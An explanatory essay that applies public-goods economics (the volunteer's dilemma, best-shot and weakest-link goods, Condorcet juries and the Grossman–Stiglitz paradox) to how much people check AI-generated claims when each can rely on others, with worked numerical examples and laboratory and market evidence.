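# Free-riding on verification: how much checking of AI claims survives when everyone can rely on others

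## What does it mean to free-ride on someone else's check?

Free-riding on verification means relying on a claim and leaving somebody else to test it. The claim may be a citation in a legal brief, a benchmark score, a piece of code or a paragraph that a chatbot wrote. Testing it takes time and often expertise. The tester does all of this work, while everyone who hears the result can benefit. Economists have long studied the same pattern in street lighting and national defence, and they have a fairly settled explanation of why groups end up with less of such things than they want. AI adds to the amount of testing needed. Zong and Zhang (2026) argue in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* that it reduces the work of producing plausible research faster than the work of evaluating it.

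A check is any act that takes effort and tests whether a claim is true, such as opening the cited source, rerunning the code or redoing the proof. Rereading the claim and finding it plausible does not count. Free-riding means relying on a check that someone else does, or that one expects someone else to do. This can be a sensible decision, whereas believing without evidence that somebody has already checked is a mistake about the facts. The two look the same to an observer because in both cases the person doesn't open the source.

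### When a check is worth making

Suppose one check of a claim costs c = $2, the claim has a p = 5% chance of being false, and each user who relies on it when it is false loses L = $200. Let n be the number of users. If nobody checks the claim, each user loses pL = 0.05 × $200 = $10 on average. For simplicity, we assume that a check always gives the right answer and that a user who learns the claim is false drops it and loses nothing.

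Start with a single user. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), a model of academic reading when papers cost almost nothing to write, gives the reader of a paper three options. With V for the value of using a true claim, and the other symbols as above, they pay:

- ignore the claim: 0
- trust it unchecked: (1 − p)V − pL
- check it, and use it only if it is true: (1 − p)V − c

Subtract the second line from the third and V drops out. Checking beats trusting when c < pL, which is the private rule. In the example $2 is less than $10, so a lone user checks and comes out $8 ahead on average. (Ignoring the claim only becomes attractive if it is worth little even when true. Here a user would rather ignore it than trust it blindly if V were below about $10.50. Assume V is well above that.)

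If 100 people rely on the same claim and nobody checks it, the group loses $1,000 on average. If one of them checks it and tells the others, the group spends $2. So a check is worthwhile for the group whenever c < npL, which is the social rule. The $1,000 average combines a 19-in-20 chance of losing nothing with a 1-in-20 chance that all 100 users are wrong together and lose $20,000 in total.

### Why a published result is a public good

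Economists usually call a good public if it is non-rivalrous and non-excludable. Non-rivalrous, Paul Samuelson's criterion from 1954, means that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Non-excludable, which Richard Musgrave added in 1959, means that the provider cannot keep other people from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a man who pays for a streetlight and cannot stop his neighbour from benefiting. A grain of rice is both rivalrous and excludable.

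Once published, the result of a check fits the definition well. Suppose a reader opens a cited source, finds that it does not support the claim, and posts a note saying so. A thousand people can read the note without using it up. Anyone can also repeat its content in one sentence, so charging for it is hard. Under the ordinary efficiency condition, society should produce such a good if the total that everyone would pay for it exceeds its cost. Each of the n users would pay up to pL for the result.

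Free-riding on a check depends on its results being published. A testing service that sells its findings to subscribers supplies what economists call a club good, which is non-rivalrous but excludable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that private incentives encourage firms to keep verification data as a "proprietary moat", so firms repeat errors that another firm has already found. Academics can also keep their checks private without meaning to. Zong and Zhang say that researchers check proofs, run code and compare baselines whenever they cite, teach or extend a paper, and that most of this work stays private. They don't measure how much of it is wasted as a result.

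### Two reasons why nobody checks

With 100 users and a $2 check, the group stands to gain $998 from checking, yet it can end up with nobody checking for more than one reason.

A *waiting problem* arises when checking would be worth the cost to a lone user (c < pL), but each user holds back because one of the others may do it. A user who knew that the other 99 would not check would spend $2 to avoid an average loss of $10, but would keep the $2 if they knew someone else would check. The best choice therefore depends on what each user expects the others to do, and working out how often the check gets done takes game theory.

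A *funding problem* arises when a check is worth its cost to the group but not to any single user (pL < c < npL). The cost might rise to $50, for example, if the source is behind a paywall and in a language that none of the users read. A user who spends $50 to avoid an average loss of $10 is $40 worse off, even if she is certain that nobody else will check. The group would still gain $950 from the check. A group of six is large enough for this problem to arise, because its combined average loss is $60.

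| Cost of one check | Gain to a lone user who checks | Gain to 100 users from one shared check | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $8 | $998 | Each waits for the others |
| $50 | −$40 | $950 | No single user can justify the cost |
| $2,000 | −$1,990 | −$1,000 | Nothing: the check is not worth making |

Philosophers draw a similar distinction. In *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?*, List and Pettit (2003) describe jurors who copy the majority because they think the others judged independently. A juror who suspects that the others are copying too loses the reason to copy. List and Pettit contrast this with the classical free-riding problem, in which holding back is the better choice under all or most assumptions about what others do. The $50 check is classical in this sense, but the $2 check is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives a more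 everyday example of the non-classical kind, in which someone who would happily avoid paying for a police force that millions support might well join a local patrol if there were no police. The same entry reserves the phrase "free riding" for cases where somebody does produce the good, so if nobody pays for the $50 check, there is a free rider problem but nobody is free riding.

In the $50 case, the users want one check, funded by a hundred payments of 50 cents. A hundred separate checks would cost $5,000, five times the average damage from having none. So if cooperating means making one's own check, the case is not quite a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard game in which each player does better by not cooperating, although all would be better off if all cooperated.

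The distinction matters for what would help. In the waiting problem it is enough to settle whose turn it is, because a user who knows that nobody else will check has an $8 reason to do it herself. Settling whose turn it is does nothing for the $50 check. The person chosen would still be $40 out of pocket, and somebody would have to pay her. (The exception is a user with far more than $200 at stake, who might pay for the check alone; the economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member privileged.)

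### One check or many

So far a single check has been enough for everybody. That is not true of all checking, and the difference affects how much free-riding to expect. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, separated public goods by the way individual contributions combine. If xᵢ is what member i contributes and X is what the group ends up with, the main cases are:

- total effort (Hirshleifer's "summation"): X is the sum of all the xᵢ
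- weakest link: X is the smallest xᵢ
- best shot: X is the largest xᵢ

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian (2004) uses a city's defences to illustrate three ways a system's reliability can depend on individual effort. The strength of a wall may depend on the combined work of all its builders, or on its height at the lowest point. Or the city may have several walls, of which only the highest matters.

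Hirshleifer concluded that groups fall further short of the right amount under best shot than under summation, and less far short under weakest link. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in a laboratory experiment where players chose one after another, and reported strong agreement with the theory. Their games involved contributions to public goods in general, so the results support the pattern but don't show how people behave when the contribution is a check.

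Refuting a single claim is a best-shot good. Once one person has shown that a cited case does not exist, ten more people searching for it add nothing. The $2 claim is of this kind. In Varian's model, only the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes any effort, and that need not be the person who could check the claim most easily. A lawyer whose case depends on a statistical claim may spend a day checking it, even though a statistician with no stake in the case could settle it in ten minutes.

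A long document is closer to total effort, because errors can be anywhere in it. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculated how little a partial check proves. Suppose a document contains 80 claims, two of them false, and a reader checks five at random. The chance of missing both false claims is 75/80 × 74/79, or about 88%. With ten claims instead of 80, it is about 22%. A reader who starts at even odds that the document is sound can be about 82% confident after a clean check of the short document, but only 53% confident after the same check of the long one. To reach 80% confidence, the reader must check five claims out of ten, or 40 out of 80. Bańka and Chudziak confirmed the pattern on test documents assembled from labelled claims. They assumed a checker who never errs, so real checks would prove rather less.

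A group of readers can check more claims than one reader could if they divide the work. Given 80 claims, sixteen people who each take a different five cover all of them. If they each pick five at random, about 28 claims go unchecked. Each person also has to publish what they checked, since a check of one lemma or one reference supports a statement about that component only.

Larger audiences do not solve the problem either. Suppose the errors in a long document cost each user $10 on average, and checking each further part costs $2 and halves the remaining expected loss. The first check saves a user $5, the second $2.50 and the third $1.25, so a lone user stops after two. With 100 users, still no individual has a reason to add a third. Eight checks would be best for the group, since the eighth saves it about $3.90 and the ninth slightly less than $2. Varian derives the general result that,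 with identical people, the total effort they choose individually stays constant as their number grows, while the best amount for the group rises. In this example, the first two checks face a waiting problem, and the next six face a funding problem.

Certifying something can be a weakest-link good. Suppose three referees split a proof between them and none looks at another's part. The proof is then about as trustworthy as its most carelessly checked third, although anyone who wants to refute it still needs only one error. Free-riding is less of a worry here, because a referee who slacks cannot count on the others to make up for it. Varian finds that when people are identical, the effort they choose can match what is best for the group, whatever its size. But lower levels of effort are also stable, because a referee who expects the others to skim gains nothing by being thorough. When some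 people find the effort more burdensome than others do, larger teams become less reliable, because the person who finds it most burdensome sets the standard for everyone.

### What free-riding requires

Free-riding requires the same claim to reach many users. If one person reads a chatbot's answer once, n is 1, the private and social rules are the same, and there is nobody to free-ride on. This changes when that person pastes the answer into a report that others use.

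People also have to share their results, or at least expect others to. If the hundred users of the $2 claim couldn't share results, each would check it separately and the group would spend $200. That is a hundred times the cost of one shared check, but much less than the $1,000 they would lose if everyone waited for someone else to check. Being unable to share has no such benefit for the $50 check, because nobody would make it. Sharing can matter even when it isn't certain. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) points out that a fixed chance of somebody broadcasting a result is enough to inform a large audience at little expected cost to each member.

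Finally, the cost of a check has to stay with the person who does it. In the model of AI-generated errors in *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026), each person bears the burden of her own checking, and some of the benefit goes to her neighbours. Neighbours' efforts reinforce each other in that model, so others' checking doesn't lead anyone to check less, which is the reverse of the best-shot case. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) considers workers who can pass on AI output with or without verifying it. In that paper, rewarding verification leads more of them to verify, though the effect varies with their abilities. In the running example, two cents from each user would cover the $2 check, and 50 cents each would cover the $50 one. Collecting the money is hard because a user who refuses to pay can still read the published result.

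## How much checking survives when each user can leave it to the others?

Suppose all users of the $2 claim must decide at the same time whether to check it, without talking to each other first. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses games of this kind, in which one volunteer can provide something for everyone at her own expense, and everyone loses if nobody volunteers. The best choice in such a game depends on what the others do, which makes the $2 claim a waiting problem.

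### The calculation

With n users, there are n stable outcomes in which one person checks and the others don't. Any of these would be ideal for the group, which gets a guaranteed check for $2. But as Diekmann (1993) observed, groups usually cannot reach such an outcome without coordination, and identical users cannot tell which of them should check. If they all behave alike, they end up in a mixed equilibrium, where each user checks with the same probability q and none gains by changing it.

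To find q, compare the costs of the two options. A user who checks pays c. A user who doesn't check loses pL on average if none of the other n − 1 users checks either, and the chance of that is (1 − q)^(n − 1). If checking were the cheaper option, everyone would check, and then each could safely stop. If it were the dearer one, nobody would check, and then it would pay to start. So the two costs must be equal:

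- (1 − q)^(n − 1) × pL = c
- therefore (1 − q)^(n − 1) = c/(pL)
- and q = 1 − (c/(pL))^(1/(n − 1))

The claim goes unchecked if all n users skip it, which has probability (1 − q)^n = (c/(pL))^(n/(n − 1)). In the running example c/(pL) is $2/$10, or 0.2.

| Users | Chance that a given user checks | Expected number of checks | Chance that nobody checks | Expected cost to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
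| 2 | 80% | 1.60 | 4% | $4 |
| 10 | 16% | 1.64 | 17% | $20 |
| 100 | 1.6% | 1.61 | 20% | $200 |
| 1,000 | 0.16% | 1.61 | 20% | $2,000 |

As the group grows, each user checks far less often, but the expected number of checks hardly changes. The detection rate falls from 96% with two users and levels off at about 80%. A user is indifferent between checking and skipping only if there is a 20% chance that all the others skip. With two users, each therefore skips 20% of the time, and the chance that both skip is 20% × 20% = 4%. With 100 users, each user almost always skips, so counting her own decision as well leaves the chance that nobody checks close to 20%.

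In equilibrium, each user expects to lose $2 whether or not she checks, so 100 users expect to lose $200 in total. About $3 of this is spent on checks, and the other $197 is damage from false claims that nobody checked. Assigning one user to check would cost the group $2. In this equilibrium the users gain nothing from being able to share results, because 100 separate checks would also cost $200. Diekmann likewise found that the mixed equilibrium yields very low payoffs.

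Most of this waste comes from each user counting only her own losses, and much less comes from poor coordination. Suppose the 100 users still act independently, but each checks as often as would be best for the group. The condition becomes (1 − q)^(n − 1) = c/(npL), which raises q from 1.6% to 6.1%. About six users then check, the claim goes unchecked 0.2% of the time, and the total cost falls by $186 to $14. Coordinating to choose a single checker would save another $12.

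### What the result depends on

Users have to be right about how often the others check. In the example, a user will check if they think the chance that somebody else checks is below 80%, and won't if they think it is above 80%. If everyone wrongly puts it at 90%, nobody checks and the group loses $1,000 on average.

People may also be unsure of the odds. In *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, Guha (2020) modelled players who are somewhat averse to this uncertainty, known as ambiguity. As the group grows, the chance that somebody volunteers may fall at first, but it reaches 100% in larger groups, where some people always volunteer and others never do.

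The users also need equal stakes. Suppose an unchecked claim would lose one user $40 on average and the other $10. The first is indifferent between checking and not checking only if the second checks 95% of the time, while the second is indifferent if the first checks 80% of the time. The person with four times as much at stake would then check less often, which is hard to believe. It seems more likely that both would expect the first user to check, and that she would check every time.

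A smaller pool of potential checkers also makes a check more likely. If everyone knows that 98 of the 100 users never check, the other two are in the two-person game, and the claim goes unchecked 4% of the time instead of 20%.

If users publish only some of their checks, they check more but are no safer. If each check has a 50% chance of reaching the other users, each user checks about 3.2% of the time, twice as often as before, which brings the number of published checks back to 1.6. The extra checks protect only the people who make them.

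Checks can also fail. Suppose a check exposes a false claim only 80% of the time. It then reduces a lone user's average loss by $8 instead of $10, so the critical ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.25. If different checkers miss different claims, about 25% of false claims survive in a large group. If they all miss the same ones (correlated errors), 20% of false claims escape every check and a quarter of the rest go unchecked, so 40% survive.

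### What people do in experiments

Laboratory groups of two or three behave roughly as the mixed equilibrium predicts, but larger groups do much better than it predicts. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017), subjects played for money in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 over 20 rounds. If at least one member volunteered, everyone received 1, but volunteers had 0.2 deducted. If nobody volunteered, everyone received 0.2. The equivalent of c/(pL) is therefore 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, close to the 0.2 in the running example.

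People volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups had fewer rounds without any volunteer, whereas the theory predicts more. *Application*, a chapter on statistical estimation, refits one of the original study's models to the original data and obtains the volunteering rates in the third column below. These rates are smoothed estimates, not raw frequencies, and the last column is calculated from them.

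| Group size | Volunteering rate, theory | Volunteering rate, fitted | No volunteer, theory | No volunteer, from fitted rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

The fitted model is a quantal response equilibrium, in which people tend to choose the better option but make mistakes, especially when the options are close in value. Mistakes pull the volunteering rate towards 50%, lowering it from 75% to 67% in a pair and raising it from 12% to 20% in a group of 12. Because the larger group needs only one volunteer among its 12 members, that increase makes it much less likely that nobody volunteers. Goeree and colleagues found that individuals differed more than this model allows. They tried versions in which some people enjoy volunteering, or dislike duplicating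 someone else's effort.

Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested groups of up to about 100 people. Each of 648 subjects in Amsterdam and Valencia made a single decision. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 in some groups and €8 in others. In the group of 103 where it cost €5, the theory predicts that fewer than 1% volunteer and that half the time nobody does, but 21%, or about 22 people, volunteered. In the group of 92 where it cost €8, the theory predicts that nobody volunteers about 80% of the time, but 18% volunteered.

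Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, compared with 67% of the groups of three at €5 and 41% at €8. The largest groups spent a lot on surplus volunteers but still earned 1.8 times (at €5) and 4.3 times (at €8) what they would have earned in the mixed equilibrium. If 21 of the 100 users checked the $2 claim, the group would likewise spend $42 instead of $200 and miss almost nothing.

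The two largest group sizes had only one group per cost level, though the individual rates are based on many separate decisions. Subjects also had no chance to learn. Kopányi-Peuker suggests that with repetition they might have moved towards the predicted rates, or left the task to a few regular volunteers. Larger groups kept their advantage over 20 rounds in the experiment by Goeree and colleagues, but the largest group there had only 12 members.

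Some people may want to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, put subjects in groups of two to eight and gave everyone except one member a $10 bonus. Any of the others could give up $1 (or $4, in some sessions) so that this member received as much as the donor kept. Only the first volunteer paid, so people who just wanted someone to help had reason to wait until the last moment of the 30-second window. Yet 15% volunteered at the first possible instant when helping cost $4 and was anonymous, and 36% did so when it cost $1 and the experimenters named the donors publicly.

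A few such enthusiasts would not raise the detection rate for the $2 claim. If fewer than 1.6% of users always check, the others check just enough less to leave the rate unchanged. Above 1.6%, the others stop checking altogether, and detection depends entirely on the enthusiasts. At 5%, the chance that a group of 100 contains none is 0.6%. A share well below what Bergstrom and colleagues measured would therefore solve the problem, if enthusiasm for giving up a dollar carries over to opening a cited source.

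People can often wait to see whether someone else will volunteer. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) showed that when players can see what the others do, they have to decide how long to hold out in the hope that someone else steps in. Kopányi-Peuker describes a study by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited all three. About 84% of the groups succeeded, roughly two-thirds of them in the last moments. A check that comes that late may not help people who have already acted on the claim.

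All these experiments made the need for a volunteer obvious. Subjects knew how many others were in the group and could volunteer by pressing a button. A reader of an AI-written report may not know who else relies on it or whether anyone has checked it, and checking it may take an afternoon. The results are good evidence against the prediction that large groups whose members understand the situation must do badly, but weaker evidence about readers who never ask whether a claim needs checking.

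### Committees that pay for information

One user who refutes the $2 claim can settle the matter for everyone, but members of a jury or review panel often cannot prove what they have found and can only vote on it. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows if each member judges independently and is right more often than not. But members may not bother to inform themselves if it takes effort, and Mukhopadhaya (2003) showed that a larger jury can then decide worse than a smaller one.

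Suppose each juror values a correct verdict at $100, and following the evidence takes effort worth $12. Suppose also that an attentive juror is right 80% of the time and an inattentive one votes at random.

- One juror: attention raises the chance of a correct verdict from 50% to 80%, which is worth $30. She pays attention, and the verdict is right 80% of the time.
- Three jurors: a juror's vote matters only if the other two disagree. If all three behave alike, each pays attention about 75% of the time, and the majority is right about 81% of the time.
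- Five jurors: a juror's vote matters only if the other four split evenly, which happens at most three times in eight. Attention is worth at most 0.3 × 3/8 × $100 = $11.25, less than its cost. Nobody pays attention, and the verdict is a coin toss.

Five attentive jurors would have been right 94% of the time. Much of the problem comes from inattentive jurors voting at random. If they abstained instead, a single attentive juror could decide the case, and attention would again be worth $30 to a juror who expected the others to be inattentive. The jurors would then face the volunteer's dilemma again.

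Jurors can also save effort by copying, which List and Pettit call epistemic free-riding. Copying can even make the individual juror more accurate. Someone who would be right 80% of the time on her own is right 94% of the time if she copies the majority of five attentive, independent colleagues. But copying harms people who rely on the vote count. If one juror pays attention and the other eleven copy her, their 12 to 0 vote is right only 80% of the time. Unlike a user who leaves the $2 claim to others, a juror who copies adds a vote that looks like evidence.

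### Two other structures

Some recent work on AI assumes different incentives for checking. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. People can either use AI responsibly, verifying its output when needed, or delegate as much as possible. In this model, each person does better by delegating whatever the others do, which isn't true of the $2 claim.

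Hila assumes this ranking of payoffs rather than deriving it from costs. The ranking can arise when people depend on each other's work. Suppose two colleagues each write half of a report with AI. An unchecked half costs each of them $10 on average, and checking a half costs its author $15. If both check, each loses $15, and if neither does, each loses $20. If only one checks, she loses $25 (her own check plus the damage from her colleague's half), while her colleague loses $10. Each saves $5 by skipping her own check, whatever the other does. The two checks cover different material, so neither can replace the other.

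Competition can make this worse, in Hila's view. Once most people delegate, those who still verify are at a disadvantage and may give up, an outcome Hila calls "delegation lock-in". Hila also describes an outcome in which a minority keeps verifying because its members care about reliability or understanding, though Hila offers no data on how many people are like this. The mixed equilibrium also leaves a few people checking, but they do so because checks are scarce, and would stop if others did more.

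In *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, checks reinforce each other, which makes them what economists call strategic complements. For example, two people might each hold half of a dataset. Each gains $10 if both halves are checked and nothing if only one is. If a check costs $2, each will check if they expect the other to, and won't otherwise. Neither free-rides, but they can get stuck with neither checking.

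That paper also connects checking to the spread of errors. Let α be how strongly a social network amplifies errors, μ the share of people's information that comes from AI, and δ the share of error that verification (or forgetting) removes each period. With the AI's own error held fixed, each period multiplies the errors already circulating by α(1 − μ)(1 − δ). If α = 1.5 and μ = 20%, this product is 0.9 when δ is 25%, so errors level off, and 1.08 when δ is 10%, so they keep growing. A modest fall in checking can therefore turn stable errors into growing ones. In the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, the share of false claims that escape detection levels off at about 20% as users are added.

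The three structures predict different reactions to what other people do:

| Structure | If others don't check | If others do check |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma | Check | Don't check |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Don't check | Don't check |
| Strategic complements | Don't check | Check |

The laboratory experiments can't show which of these describes the checking of AI output, because the experimenters built the volunteer's dilemma into the payoffs. Kopányi-Peuker's non-volunteers tended to say they had expected others to volunteer, but that is how people reason in a game where one volunteer is enough.

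A better test would use real work, with an organisation paying someone to check the AI-written material in a random half of its shared documents. It would tell the readers of those documents about the check and record how often everyone else opens the sources in each half. The result would point to the volunteer's dilemma if others check less when there is a paid checker, and to complements if they check more. Little checking in either half would fit the prisoner's dilemma, but it could also mean that readers don't think the material is worth checking at all. To separate these two explanations, the organisation would have to tell readers how often such material is wrong and how much harm an error would do them. It would have to tell the readers of both halves, because hearing about a paid check might itself make people suspect that the document needs one.

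## Why can a shared answer not stay fully reliable if checking is costly?

A share price is a kind of shared answer. It reflects what traders believe a company is worth, and anyone can read it without studying the company. If the price were always right, nobody would have a reason to pay for research, but without research the price could not stay right. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, modeled this problem and calculated how much traders can learn from a price when information is costly. Part of their result carries over to AI answers, but traders in the model can profit from other people's mistakes, while users of an AI system rarely can.

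### How a market pays for research

The model has a safe asset and a risky one. The return on the risky asset is u = θ + ε. A trader can learn θ by paying c, but nobody can learn ε in advance. For a farming company, θ might be the acreage it has planted, which an analyst can find out with some work, and ε might be next summer's weather. The traders are alike except that only some, the informed, have paid to learn θ.

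Informed traders buy more when θ is high, which raises the price. Uninformed traders see only the price, but they know from experience how prices and returns go together, so they infer from a high price that θ is probably high. They can't be sure, because the supply of the asset also varies at random, which economists call noise, and they don't observe it. A low price may mean that informed traders have learned bad news, or that many owners happen to be selling for unrelated reasons, such as to pay for a house.

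As more traders pay to learn θ, each gains less from knowing it. The price follows θ more closely, so uninformed traders learn more from it for free, and each informed trader has fewer uninformed ones to profit from. The share of informed traders therefore adjusts until both groups do equally well after the cost of research. Grossman and Stiglitz call this "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", with the price just wrong enough to make research worth paying for.

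### The formula

Let ρ² be the squared correlation between the price and θ. It is 1 if the price reveals θ completely and 0 if it reveals nothing. Let a be the traders' risk aversion, and let g, the quality of the information, be the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. (Grossman and Stiglitz write n for g.) If g = 4, research can explain 80% of the variation in returns.

Take the variance of ε as the unit. An informed trader still faces a variance of 1, because nobody can predict ε. An uninformed trader faces 1 + g(1 − ρ²), because the price leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance of θ hidden from her. Grossman and Stiglitz assume normal distributions and constant absolute risk aversion, which means that a trader would stake the same number of dollars on a given bet whether she was rich or poor. Under these assumptions, paying and not paying are equally attractive when the uninformed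 trader's variance is e^(2ac) times the informed trader's:

- 1 + g(1 − ρ²) = e^(2ac)
- therefore 1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1)/g

The product ac is the cost of research relative to the trader's tolerance for risk. If a is 0.001 per dollar, research costing $50 gives ac = 0.05, and research costing $200 gives ac = 0.2. With g = 4, the results are:

- ac = 0.05: 1 − ρ² = 0.105/4 = 0.026, so ρ² is about 0.97
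- ac = 0.2: 1 − ρ² = 0.492/4 = 0.123, so ρ² is about 0.88

Once ac reaches about 0.80, research isn't worth its cost even to a trader who would be the only one doing it. Nobody pays for it, so the price contains no information about θ.

Noise doesn't appear in the formula. If the random swings in supply double in size, the price becomes harder to read, so learning θ becomes more profitable and more traders pay for it. In the model, the share of informed traders also doubles, say from 10% to 20%, and ρ² returns to its original value. Further noise makes the price less informative only when every trader is already informed.

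The uninformed trader's risk doesn't depend on how much there is to find out either. If the variance of θ doubles and that of ε stays the same, g rises from 4 to 8. The hidden fraction of θ's variance halves, but that variance has doubled, so the hidden amount stays the same.

### Why the market breaks down without noise

Now suppose supply is fixed and everyone knows it. The price can then change only because of θ, so trading by even a few informed traders would reveal θ completely. Each of them could stop paying for research and read θ off the price. But if nobody pays, the price reveals nothing about θ, and anyone can gain by paying if research is cheap enough (ac below about 0.80 for g = 4). Neither situation can last, so no competitive equilibrium exists, a result known as the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox.

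A tiny amount of noise restores an equilibrium. As the noise shrinks towards zero, so does the share of informed traders, while ρ² stays at 0.97 or 0.88. Trade also falls towards zero, because people with nearly identical beliefs have little reason to trade. Since running a market costs money, Grossman and Stiglitz expect it to close for lack of trade before the noise disappears.

The paradox depends on traders being competitive, meaning that each assumes she is too small for her own decision to affect what the price reveals. The volunteer's dilemma avoids the paradox because a lone checker knows that the claim will go unchecked if she stops. Vives (2014), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, describes a similar result for markets. Matthew Jackson showed in 1991 that prices can sometimes fully reveal costly information if traders realise that they influence the price.

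### Buying information in the laboratory

Sunder (1992), in *Market for Information*, ran laboratory markets for an asset with an uncertain dividend and sold information about the dividend in two ways. In one design, a fixed number of the highest bidders received the information. Trading then revealed it to everyone else, and the price people would pay for it fell close to zero. In the other design, the price was fixed and fairly high, and the number of buyers tended to adjust until they recovered what they had spent, as the model predicts.

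Informed and uninformed traders should earn the same after costs, but people sometimes buy more information than is profitable. *Costly Information Acquisition, Social Networks and Asset Prices* (Halim, Riyanto and Roy, 2017) cites an experiment by Huber, Angerer and Kirchler showing that informed traders can earn lower net profits than uninformed ones. *Information, Asset Price Volatility, and Liquidity* (Friedman, Gu and Zheng, 2025) reports a newer experiment that varied the cost of private information in a laboratory bond market. The data supported most of the predictions of a model built to match the experiment.

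Halim and colleagues' own experiment is closer to sharing checks. They put 192 students in Singapore into groups of eight to trade an asset that paid out in only one of two equally likely states. Before trading, each student could buy imperfect signals about the state. In some groups, every signal a student bought also went automatically to the students connected to her. When everyone was connected, the proportion who bought nothing was about 55% higher than without sharing. Prices in these groups reflected more of the information the group had, but the group had bought less information, and prices predicted the state no better than without sharing.

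The students' net earnings rose because they spent less on signals. This doesn't show that free-riding was harmless, because trading only moves money between participants, so an inaccurate price cannot reduce the group's total earnings. With the $2 claim, however, a false answer costs the group money.

### Has index investing made prices less informative?

An index fund buys the shares in an index without researching any of them, and so relies on the research of other investors. Coles, Heath and Ringgenberg (2022), in *On Index Investing*, added this option to the Grossman–Stiglitz model. When indexing becomes cheaper, more investors choose it and the total amount of research falls. Prices remain just as informative, because if they became less so, research would become more profitable and some investors would return to it.

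They tested this with companies that moved between two US share indexes from 2007 to 2016. The Russell 1000 covers the largest companies and the Russell 2000 the next largest. A company that drops from the Russell 1000 to the top of the Russell 2000 becomes one of the biggest in its index, so passive funds, which track the index, buy more of it. Ownership by passive funds rose by about 2% of the company's market value, and ownership by active funds fell by a similar amount. Google searches about the stock then fell by 3.8%, views of its official filings by 14.1% and analyst reports by 10.8%.

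Coles and colleagues found no measurable change in price efficiency when they tested for predictable patterns in returns, known kinds of mispricing and slow reactions to earnings announcements. Their tests could reliably detect effects of one-sixth to one-third of a standard deviation, depending on the measure.

*Passive Ownership and Price Informativeness* is less reassuring. It measures how much of the news in an earnings announcement is already reflected in the share price beforehand, and estimates that 30 years of growth in passive ownership reduced that amount by about a quarter of its average, or one-sixth of a standard deviation. Coles and colleagues studied a much smaller change in ownership, and the smallest effect they could have detected was about that size, so the two results may well be compatible. The comparison is rough because the papers use different measures.

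Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche (2025), in *How Competitive Is the Stock Market?*, estimated how far investors make up for each other. When the investors around her trade less aggressively, an investor trades more aggressively, but this offsets only two-thirds of the original change. In the model of Coles and colleagues, the adjustment would be complete. (Haddad and colleagues measured how strongly investors trade, which isn't the same as how much research they do.)

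In the working paper *Does Joining the S&P 500 Index Hurt Firms?*, Bennett, Stulz and Wang (2020) found that a company's share price becomes less informative after the company joins the S&P 500. By contrast, a working paper by Buss and Sundaresan (2020) found that stocks with large passive ownership tend to have more informative prices. They argue that passive owners make it easier for companies to take risks, which gives active investors more to find out.

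The effect of index funds on market efficiency also depends on who switches to them. In the Kent Clark Center's poll of economists, *Passive Investing*, John Campbell of Harvard was uncertain whether passive investing had measurably harmed market efficiency. He commented that if index funds replace active investors who were losing money, informed traders lose profits but prices don't necessarily become less efficient. In the Grossman–Stiglitz model, those investors would count as noise, and less noise leads to less research while prices stay equally informative.

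The model explains less well how much investors spend on information. In equilibrium, information should be worth what it costs, but *The Value of Information* (2026) finds that its value is puzzlingly small compared with the fees of active funds. One interpretation in the paper is that the stock market is already highly efficient. The paper also cites evidence that prices have become more informative since the 1960s, especially for large growth companies. The remaining researchers probably make up for most of the research that index investors don't do, but probably not all of it.

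AI has begun to lower the cost of research. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites Lopez-Lira and Tang's finding that GPT-4 could predict share returns from company news, but that returns became less predictable as more people used language models. This decline follows from the economic model, in which information loses value as more traders have it.

### Two ways around the paradox

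Grossman and Stiglitz's model has an equilibrium only if there is noise. Breugem (2026), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise*, argues that the noise is necessary only because they assume constant absolute risk aversion. Under other attitudes to risk, the price does not reveal all the information, even without noise.

The simplest case is an asset that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Independent pieces of evidence combine by adding their log-odds (the logarithm of the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). With constant absolute risk aversion, the log-odds of the price are an average of the traders' log-odds, so a reader can work back from the price to the combined evidence. If traders instead stake amounts in proportion to their wealth, as they do with logarithmic utility, the price is an average of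 their probabilities.

Suppose three equally wealthy traders start from even odds, receive independent evidence, and then put the probability of an event at 88%, 12% and 88%. The second trader's evidence cancels out the first's, so the combined evidence supports 88%. If all three had arrived at 66%, the combined evidence would also support 88%. But the price, which is the average of their probabilities, would be 63% in the first case and 66% in the second. The price depends on how the evidence is spread among the traders as well as on its total strength, so nobody can recover the total from the price alone.

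Traders can then revise their beliefs after seeing the price. In Breugem's numerical solution for the first case, with somewhat less risk-averse traders, the price settles at 79%, still below 88%. Research is therefore worth paying for even without noise, and the paradox disappears.

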